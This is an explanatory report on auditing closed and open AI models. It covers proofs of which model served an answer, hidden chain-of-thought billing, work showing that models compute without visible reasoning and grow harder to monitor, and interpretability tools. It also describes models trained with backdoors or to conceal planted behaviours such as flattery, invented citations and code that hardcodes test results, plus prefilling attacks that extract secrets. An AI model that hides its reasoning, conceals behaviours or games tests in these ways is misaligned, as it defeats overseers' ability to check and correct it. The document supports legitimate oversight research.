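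Even with a reference, these tests are sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on six test services whose models they knew. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. For the MMD test, these rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. All three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Apparently, a service can run the right model, or something very like it, and still be useless for measuring what that model can do.

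### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A cooperating provider can attach evidence to each answer without publishing its weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights, much like a hash, that it cannot later claim came from other weights. For each answer, it then produces a cryptographic proof that the committed weights give exactly that answer to the user's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

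Anyone can check a calculation without repeating it. In a classical method for checking that A × B = C for matrices, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and if C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, and modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to the whole computation, including parts that the checker can't see.

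Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and the user takes about 2 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method runs thousands of times faster but checks only a path through the network, not every step.

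*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's reply, including the random draws and the decision to stop. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs about 6 cents in GPU time for 4,096 tokens. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the paper recommends the system for open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes for comparison, hides the weights and has handled the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters. But by default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token and takes the most probable one as correct, so it does not check random sampling. A provider using FlashProve this way could also cut a reply short and still have a valid proof for the shorter reply.

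Both systems replace the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. The provider must then serve this altered model. On a standard test text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the ordinary version had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves that each step of the ordinary calculation stayed within permitted rounding limits, so providers can keep their existing software and don't have to alter the model. This is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

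Secure hardware is an alternative that requires much less computation. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's, have a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot alter without being detected. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. Users check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect, a procedure called attestation. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B this way on one GPU, it processed 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% fewer with a single request. Users have to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. They also need to know what the hashed software does, so in practice its source code has to be public.

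| Method | What it establishes | Weights stay secret | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Committed weights gave this output | Yes | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run |
| Sable | The same, for every token of a reply | No | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | By default, one token was the most probable | Yes | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches |
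| FlashProve-Next | Ordinary serving software gave this reply | Yes, but part of the security proof is unfinished | 0.6 billion for the main timing | 450 seconds of GPU time |
| Attestation | Which software and weights the machine loaded | Yes | 8 billion in Cai and colleagues' test | 3% to 15% less output |

None of these methods can identify which model a set of secret weights belongs to. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public files of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and confirm that it matches, but with a closed model, outsiders learn only that the same unknown weights produced every answer. That becomes valuable once an auditor has examined the committed model, because users can then confirm that they are getting the model the auditor examined.

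### What the weights don't reveal about training

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over a vast number of examples, and the final file contains only the end result. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite a memorized passage, which shows that the passage was probably in the training data. If the model fails to recite it, they learn very little. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay says that releasing weights alone is "open distribution" and doesn't make a model open.

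The most common practical consequence is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it has never seen, and 30 of a benchmark's 100 problems were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorized those 30, it scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72. A better model that solves 65% of new problems and had seen none of the benchmark would score 65 and rank below it, and proving which model ran would not reveal the contamination.

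A search of the training data can miss contamination if it looks only for exact copies of the test questions. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) reports that researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate checkpoints of Ai2's model Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can also inflate apparent progress. Another group used Olmo models to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it actually relies on, and this study, like the first, required more than open weights.

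A published dataset is only the developer's claim about what it used to train the model. The developer might have left something out, such as a few documents that plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. Training a second model from the published recipe would not expose this, because rounding differences alone would make its weights differ from the original's even if the published dataset were complete.

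### Spot checks and their limits

Earlier methods deal with rounding by accepting approximate agreement. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data. A verifier repeats selected stretches of training and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, adds statistical tests that take less compute. For example, a model tends to fit data unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint fits the documents that supposedly came just before it.

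Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that both methods give only probabilistic assurance, while a few documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Spot checks are especially weak against such a small change. If a developer tampered with 10 of the 80,957 steps in a training run and a verifier checked 100 steps at random, the verifier would have about a 1.2% chance of checking at least one of the altered steps. Even then, a small change might fall within the tolerance allowed for rounding differences.

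### OPEN-1B: a training run that others can replay exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. In September 2026 they released OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose training anyone can reproduce step by step, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides up the work.

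The data also had to arrive in the same order. In ordinary training this order changes with the number of GPUs, but OPEN-1B's seed and list of source files determine a single sequence of text passages, which the software divides among the available GPUs. Finally, the GPUs had to combine their results in a fixed order.

Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. To audit a step, someone runs the work of all 48 original GPUs one after another on a single machine, adds up the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares hashes. A match means the step used only the declared data and method.

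The median step took 28 seconds on 48 Nvidia H100s, equivalent to roughly 22 minutes on one. The entire run would take a single H100 more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work among many volunteers, each of whom certifies some of the 80,957 steps. A thousand people with an H100 each could do it in under two days, though most volunteers will have slower machines. The guarantee for the whole model holds only once independent auditors have checked every step. Until then, outsiders have only spot checks, though each check is exact.

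Technical problems interrupted Gensyn's training run several times, and after each restart the software repeated some completed steps so that the team could compare the new hashes with the old. These checks are good evidence that the method works, but they are not an outside audit. RepOps is also proprietary, and auditors replay the run with the same library that produced it. Identical hashes from an independently written library would be more convincing.

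A successful audit would rule out secret additions to the data, but the declared data could still be harmful. If the public sources Gensyn used contained a poisoned document, a replay would reproduce its effect. Auditors would, however, know exactly which documents to search.

Training with exact repeatability was about five times slower than training with well-optimized standard software on the same 48 GPUs, and computing a hash at every step cut the speed by a further fifth. Partly because of this overhead, Gensyn trained the model, OPEN-1B, on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for the similar OLMo 2 1B. The run took 29.5 days. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Nobody has shown that the method is affordable for a model hundreds of times larger.

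### Proofs about private training

OPEN-1B's approach requires the developer to publish everything, which companies with closed models will not do. In principle, they could instead give a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is out of reach. One existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take more than two years, and each training step of a language model requires far more computation.

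Liang and colleagues' method lets a developer prove how well a finished model performs, but not how it was trained, even though the method's name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training". The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what the committed model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer cannot tune the model to the test, although questions from public sources may still have been in the training data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

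## Why the reasoning of closed models is hard to inspect

Proof that a particular model wrote an answer does not show how the model reached it. A reasoning model's chain of thought is the obvious place to look, but the companies behind the main closed models do not let users read it. They return the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, and charge for every token of the hidden chain of thought.

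### What the user receives and pays for

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's record of one request, which gave the reasoning model o4-mini a problem about the speed of a ship. The model produced 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. The user could read only the other 326, or 11% of the output they paid for. The hidden share is often larger. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured four OpenAI models and found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each token of the answer, so at least 96% of the output was hidden.

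Those models are now old, but OpenAI still tells developers that a request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. If a developer sets the limit too low, the model can use all of it on reasoning, and the developer pays for a request that returns no answer.

The companies' own documentation describes the following arrangements. Google's covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

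| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | Never | Never | No, only a summary |
| Summary | On request; some models may require the customer to verify its organization first | On request for newer models, by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Reported separately | Included in the billed output | Reported separately |
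| Charge | For all reasoning tokens | For all reasoning tokens | For all reasoning tokens |
| Encrypted copy | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes | Yes, though not with every response |
| Stated reason | Safety; protection against copying | "Preventing misuse" | None |

The encrypted copy lets a developer hand the reasoning back to the model later in a conversation. The developer cannot read it.

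A summary of a model's reasoning is useful for finding out why an app misbehaves, and Google recommends it for that, but it is much weaker as research data. Anthropic has a different model write the summary and states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but an outsider would need the original text to check. Anthropic's example summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 shows three lines of division. It could look exactly the same if the model had first tried to list the factors of both numbers, made a mistake and started again. A researcher therefore could not rely on the summary to count false starts or to find the step where an argument first went wrong. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer may not help either, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

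In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France, and the summary of the model's reasoning describes it considering whether to add "a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. The model's answer is one plain sentence. A reader cannot tell whether the original reasoning mentioned charm or the summarizer added it.

Summaries can also be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone replying on the company's behalf acknowledged that o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when developers had given it tools. A study of o3 that relied on its summaries would therefore have underrepresented its work with tools.

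### The reasons for withholding it

The most concrete worry is that a competitor can copy a better model by training its own on that model's output, a practice called distillation. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it contains the method as well as the result. OpenAI deletes encrypted reasoning from a conversation if the developer switches to a different family of models or a less capable one, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation".

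The fear is realistic, because DeepSeek let people read the reasoning of its open-weight model R1 and others soon collected it in bulk. One public dataset that Wang and colleagues used has 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four of R1's solutions. Another has more than 22 million examples from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

The companies also mention safety, but briefly. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "for safety" as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic cites "preventing misuse". *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* explains that raw reasoning can help attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Sun and colleagues list two further motives. Raw reasoning is long and full of backtracking, speculation and occasional false statements, so it might overwhelm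 users. Hiding the internal steps also lets a provider change its models, prompts or tools without disrupting its customers.

Sun and colleagues accept that providers will not publish everything, but they object to the lack of accountability. Only the provider can see the tokens it counts, and it profits from a higher count. A customer who suspects an error has no evidence to dispute it. The researchers want audits that check the bill without revealing the text.

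The four reasons for hiding a model's reasoning are not equally good answers to researchers who want to inspect it. Readability is a reason to hide the reasoning by default, but a company could still supply it to people who ask. The freedom to change a product unannounced is one of the things that make closed models hard to study. Preventing copying is a much better reason, since a text that lets a researcher follow every step could also be used to train a rival model. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold the text from a few auditors under contract than from the public. As for safety, reading the chain of thought is also one of the more practical ways to find out whether a model is misbehaving. A company that withholds the text can still do this itself, but outsiders have to take its word for the result.

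### Checking the bill from outside

A provider could overcharge by reporting more reasoning tokens than the model produced, or by padding the reasoning with worthless text. Nobody has shown that a major provider does either. Researchers at the University of Maryland have worked on ways for customers to detect such overcharging.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes a check that involves an independent auditor. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 512 tokens. It uses software chosen by the auditor to convert each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each token's fingerprint consists of its own embedding and its block's embedding. The provider hashes every fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It sends this hash to the auditor before it knows which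 tokens the customer will ask about.

The customer then picks some tokens at random. For each one, the provider must supply the fingerprint and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. With 8,192 tokens, each check requires 13 neighbouring hashes. If the recalculated hash matches the one the auditor already has, the token was part of the original set. A provider that had only inflated the token count on the bill would have no fingerprints for the extra tokens.

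The provider could still invent tokens and include them in the reasoning. To detect this, two small neural networks use only the embeddings to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and adds more until the reasoning passes or no blocks are left. If it never passes, the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by showing the original text.

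In tests, CoIn detected padding up to 94.7% of the time when the provider added three fake tokens for every genuine one, which would quadruple the charge for reasoning. When the fake tokens amounted to 10%, the detection rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small additions, but 10% on millions of requests is a great deal of money.

Honest providers can also fail the check. The network that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning digresses. Sun and colleagues gave the rejected blocks to a language model that could read the text, and it also judged 36.7% of the genuine blocks among them to be irrelevant to the answer. After a false alarm, a provider may have to reveal the text it wanted to protect.

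Even a successful audit exposes the embeddings of around 40% of the blocks and fewer than 4% of the tokens. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reasoning from these, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A company worried about distillation might consider that too much to reveal.

CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation and an auditor both sides trust. Wang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CoIn, later conceded that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. For example, the fingerprints show that some relevant text existed, but a cheaper model than the one advertised could have written it.

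Wang and colleagues' alternative, PALACE, uses small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The customer compares the estimate with the number on the bill. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 33% of the true length. The best versions were accurate for 88% of general questions, 65% of coding tasks, 64% of mathematics problems and 60% of medical questions. A simple predictor that used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer was accurate for 68% of general questions and 27% of mathematics problems.

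The predictor's estimates of reasoning length are too coarse to check a single request. If the true length is 8,000 tokens, any estimate from about 5,400 to 10,600 counts as accurate, so an overcharge of 20% would fall within the margin of error. Over many requests, the errors partly cancel. One version's estimate of the total was off by about 5% for general questions and 17% for medical ones, so a large customer could notice substantial and persistent overcharging. But the provider must first release genuine examples of its model's reasoning to train the predictor. If it padded those examples too, the predictor's estimates would include the padding.

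All the reasoning in these tests came from DeepSeek-R1 and a model trained on its output, because the researchers needed text whose true length they knew, which closed models do not provide. It is therefore unknown how well the methods would work on Claude, GPT or Gemini. The methods would probably not catch a provider that secretly instructs its model to reason at unnecessary length, a possibility that Sun and colleagues also raise. Customers would be paying for unnecessary tokens, but those tokens would be genuine and relevant.

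Neither method can show whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose that a model working on the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 wrote that 1071 is twice 462 with 157 left over, when the correct remainder is 147. The faulty line has the same number of steps as the correct one and is just as relevant to the answer, so CoIn would have no basis for rejecting it, and the error would not affect a prediction of length. Anyone can check this answer by division, so the error hardly matters here. But when a model judges whether a medical study is reliable or chooses which of several experiments to run, there is no such check, and the reasoning may be the main evidence that the answer deserves any trust.

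### What open weights reveal

Someone who runs an open-weight reasoning model on their own computer can read the entire chain of thought, including the false starts, and experiment on it. To test whether a step matters, they can cut the text off just before that step, have the model continue a hundred times, and see how often the answer changes. They can also alter the step. If they replace 147 with 157 in the working above and the model follows Euclid's algorithm from there, it will end with 1 instead of 21. If it still answers 21 without mentioning the error, something other than the written working probably determined the answer.

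Researchers mostly cannot insert their own text into a closed model's reasoning or answer. Anthropic's API ignores any text that a developer puts into a withheld block of reasoning, and newer Claude models do not let a developer write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

Full access to a model's chain of thought is a real advantage, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. The chain of thought is output, like the answer, and the model can do work that never appears there. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) demonstrates this with filler tokens, meaningless text that is the same for every question.

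In the test, the model has to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. In the baseline condition, it sees ten solved examples, then a new question, then the word "Answer:". In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appear between each question and its answer. These numbers carry no information about any problem, but they allow the model to do more computation, because every token passes through all the layers and later positions can draw on results from earlier ones.

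The three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, working out expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code, with 1,000 problems each. Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 percentage points across 13 models. The comparison between models leaves out variable counting, which most of them already do almost perfectly. Some of the results with the numbers 1 to 100 are below.

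| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 31.5%, 40.2% | 61.0%, 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
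| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

With 1,000 problems, differences of one or two points may be due to chance, but gains of ten points are not. The open-weight models benefited less consistently, and none improved clearly on nested arithmetic, where most already had low scores.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed a much larger gain on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but this figure is unreliable because of limits on access to the model. Opus 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning despite being instructed not to, in about 90% of its answers when it had to produce the filler itself. With most models, the experimenters prevented this by writing "Answer:" on the model's behalf. The API for Opus 4.6 does not allow that, so they had to discard the answers that contained reasoning, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

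Higher accuracy with filler does not by itself show that a model was silently working on the problem while the filler went by. Some evidence does support that explanation. For Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy in multiplication by 8.9 points, while the same filler before the question, when there was nothing yet to work on, raised it by only 1.6. But in an experiment on Qwen3-235B without the ten examples, filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the experimenters blocked the filler positions from using anything that came before them, including the question. Almost all of the gain remained, although the model could not have been calculating the answer at those positions. Filler can also affect accuracy just by changing how a model behaves. Lists of animals or fruits cut the multiplication score of another open-weight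 model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 90.6% to about zero because it stopped giving short answers.

The experiment therefore shows that meaningless text can improve a model's answers, but not how often hidden calculation is the cause. The tasks were artificial, and the gains were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning on the same problems. Baherwani and colleagues also did not test whether the words of a normal chain of thought can serve as filler, which is the most important question for someone reading one.

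Baherwani and colleagues cite several studies in which models settled on an answer and then wrote a justification for it. In one of these, *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations long before anyone could infer it from the text.

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025, however, that a model's written reasoning on hard problems will contain much of the actual work. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it produces the next token. To carry out a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On this view, a model may still invent a justification for an easy question, because it can answer without the text. The argument is plausible, and it explains why written reasoning helps so much. The reassurance it offers depends on how hard a problem has to be before a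 model needs to write anything down.

That threshold appears to be rising. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built PALACE) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial phase of training. If that holds generally, open-weight models will become harder to follow as they improve, even though every word they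 write remains public. Baherwani and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to encourage unwritten reasoning, since it costs less to serve and competitors cannot copy it from the output.

When the text leaves out some of a model's reasoning, a researcher with the weights can examine its activations. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task, and they could recover the right answer from the filler positions more often when the kind of filler helped the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with almost every kind of filler they tried, but they could only count its correct answers because they didn't have its weights.

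## Interpretability: reading a model's internal states

Interpretability research works mostly with a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 42 layers, and each one produces 3,584 of these numbers per token. Nobody can understand the numbers just by looking at them, so researchers use tools that translate them into words or categories, or they change the numbers and see how the output changes. A company can do this with its own closed models, but an outsider needs either the weights or a host that gives access to the activations.

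### Four common tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 7 before it writes anything. The researcher collects thousands of similar questions, records the activations h at the last token of each, and labels each question yes or no. Training then finds a list of coefficients w and a constant b for which

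p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 when the label is yes and close to 0 when it is no. If the probe does much better than chance on new questions, the activations contained the information. The model may still not have used it. A probe needs only read access to the activations, plus the labelled examples.

The logit lens needs no training. A model normally turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer l:

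p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here norm rescales the activations, W is the matrix that turns them into scores, and softmax is the formula for token probabilities given in the first section. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at layer l. The researcher needs both the activations and W, which is part of the weights.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

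h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Almost all the a's are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry d is a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the passages where its a is largest. One feature might respond to mentions of AI regulation. Training an SAE takes a huge number of activations, so researchers often choose a model that already has a published one.

Some features are active almost everywhere and reveal little. Researchers can down-weight these by multiplying each feature's average activation in the text under study by log(1/density), where density is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4. A feature with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 6.9, so the researcher examines it first.

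Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is usually the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer, and α sets how strongly v is applied. If the honest text gave (3, 1) and the dishonest one (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). With α at 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) would become (1, 3.5), and the model would continue from the new activation. Researchers use steering to make a model more honest, more flattering or more likely to decline a question, though too large an α makes it incoherent. Steering requires write access to the activations, but it can show that a direction affects behaviour, which the other three tools cannot do alone.

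### A word the model never says

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about a secret word but never says it, even when the user guesses correctly. The word does not appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints in its training data.

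When the secret word was "smile", the model never wrote it, but the logit lens showed the word's probability rising to a peak at around layers 30 to 37. The peaks often fell on predictable tokens, such as a comma, "a" or "the". In an SAE for layer 32, feature 9936 of about 16,000 corresponded to "smile" and was strongly active on several words of the hints.

To find a secret word automatically, the researchers averaged each token's logit-lens probability at layer 32 over a response. They discarded the tokens that the model had written and took the most probable of the rest. They tried each method on ten responses per model and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the secret word.

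| Method | Success, best guess | Success, five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | – |
| Adversarial prompts written by another model | 17.5% | – |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 70% | – |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95% | – |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE | 35% | 55% |

The logit lens therefore found words that direct questions could not, but reading the hints worked better. Cywiński and colleagues give the 95% little weight, because the hints are meant to reveal the word and a model with a hidden objective would not supply any. The 75% is also inflated relative to the methods above it, because it allows five guesses per attempt and they had one.

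Another reason for caution is that the models in the "smile" experiment learned from game conversations alone, so the peak may be higher than it would be in a model that learned its secret from more varied data. A later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reports that in an early draft, white-box methods were "unrealistically effective" on Taboo models. The training data had consisted of little besides the game, which biased the models' activations towards the secret word. The team fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations.

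### Three kinds of secret

The later paper used three families of test models. The new Taboo models hid the word "gold", "moon" or "flag". The second family, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a text encoding, but refused to reveal their contents. The third gave advice suited to a woman or, in some copies, a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of one tool.

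The logit lens and SAEs raised the auditor's success rate on ordinary questions in most settings. They gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original models, which had not yet been trained on secrets. This is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

The researchers also asked the models about the secret directly, and the models mostly refused to answer. White-box tools still beat the baseline for the hidden instructions and the user's gender, but two attacks that used only text did far better, with success rates above 90%. In one, called prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In the other, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because the model may have learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Ordinary adversarial prompts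 were much less effective because the models had been trained against them. Almost nothing worked well on the Taboo models, although prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret. Its activations then contain no trace of the secret for a tool to find. An auditor with white-box access therefore still has to ask questions that make the model use the secret.

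### AuditBench

Discovering an unknown bad behaviour is much harder than guessing a word. To test auditors on this harder problem, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained the 56 models in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, planting one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes its tests only because the expected results are built in. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

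Each behaviour appears in four differently trained models. Two learned it from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it. The other two learned it from 40,000 fictional documents describing evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them to conceal it. In one version, called SFT (supervised fine-tuning), the model imitated transcripts with the confessions removed. In the other, called KTO, it also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made it confess less.

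The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In every configuration it could chat with the test model and write instructions for it, and in 12 of the 13 it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it named ten possible behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. They ran 896 investigations per configuration, 16 for each model.

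Five of the tools were white-box: the logit lens, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The black-box tools included prefilling, having the model write the user's turn, and raw text completion, in which the model continues a text without the markers that normally divide a chat into turns. The investigator could use each of these one prompt at a time or with a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. The last black-box tool was a set of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had collected in advance.

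| Configuration | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Ordinary API | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri conversations | Ordinary API | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user's turn or text completion, one prompt at a time | Control over input format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with helper | Control over input format | 51.6% |
| User's turn with helper | Control over input format | 53.2% |
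| Text completion with helper | Control over input format | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Write access to activations | 22.3% |

Results for the white-box tools as a group and the best black-box tool depended heavily on how the test model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide it.

| Test models | Average of the five white-box tools | Text completion with helper |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
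| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, SFT | About the same as chat alone, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Transcripts, KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

Given its overall rate of 58.0%, text completion must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Nearly all of its advantage came from models trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour. When such a model continues raw text, it can easily produce another document of the same kind. A developer's real model, whose faults emerged gradually in training, would not have been trained on such documents. The headline comparison between black-box and white-box tools therefore partly reflects how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours.

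White-box tools sometimes helped the investigator. One test model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The number rose to 14 with activation oracles and to 15 with prefilling or text completion with a helper. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers, but having that model write the user's turn exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated employees of different companies.

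A tool can also produce good evidence that the investigator fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

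Some of this may be due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the tools. It is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might learn more from the same SAE output.

### Control over the input format

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but an ordinary API is not good enough for an auditor. Cywiński and colleagues use "black-box" broadly, for any technique that only feeds tokens into a model and samples the next ones, including unusual cases such as continuing a half-written user message. The three configurations that succeeded more than half the time all need this kind of control.

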